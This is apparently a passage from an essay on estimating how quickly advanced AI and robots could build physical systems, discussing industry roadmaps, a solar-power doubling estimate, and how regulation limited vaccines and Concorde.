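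A researcher who later looked into this for Muehlhauser found that the industry's planning reports had warned of the problem well in advance and got the timing about right. But the same reports, from 2001 to 2005, projected far higher speeds than processors ever reached, though they presented these figures as targets rather than predictions. Engineers evidently knew about the problem and planned as if someone would solve it.

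Such analysis is most useful for setting a lower limit on what AI could build. If a billion AIs as good as today's best experts could build some machine within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too, even though we can't predict how they would do it. If the expert-level AIs couldn't build it, smarter ones might succeed with a design nobody has considered. A failed attempt can still show which step is hard.

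Epoch knows of only one public study that combines this kind of engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robots could build, and estimated that it could double in size within weeks. Forethought's estimate for robots was roughly a year. The gap is large, but critics can examine it by asking what the panels contain and how long each part takes to make, which they can't do with a comparison to fruit flies.

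Engineering alone doesn't show whether anyone will want a machine or whether governments will allow it. Yudkowsky made this point to Christiano about vaccines, which take far longer to approve than to design, as Moderna's did. Supersonic airliners had the same trouble. Engineers had shown by 1969 that Concorde could fly, and it later crossed the Atlantic in half the usual time. But it burned a lot of fuel, and the United States and other countries banned supersonic passenger flights over land because of the noise. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since 2003.
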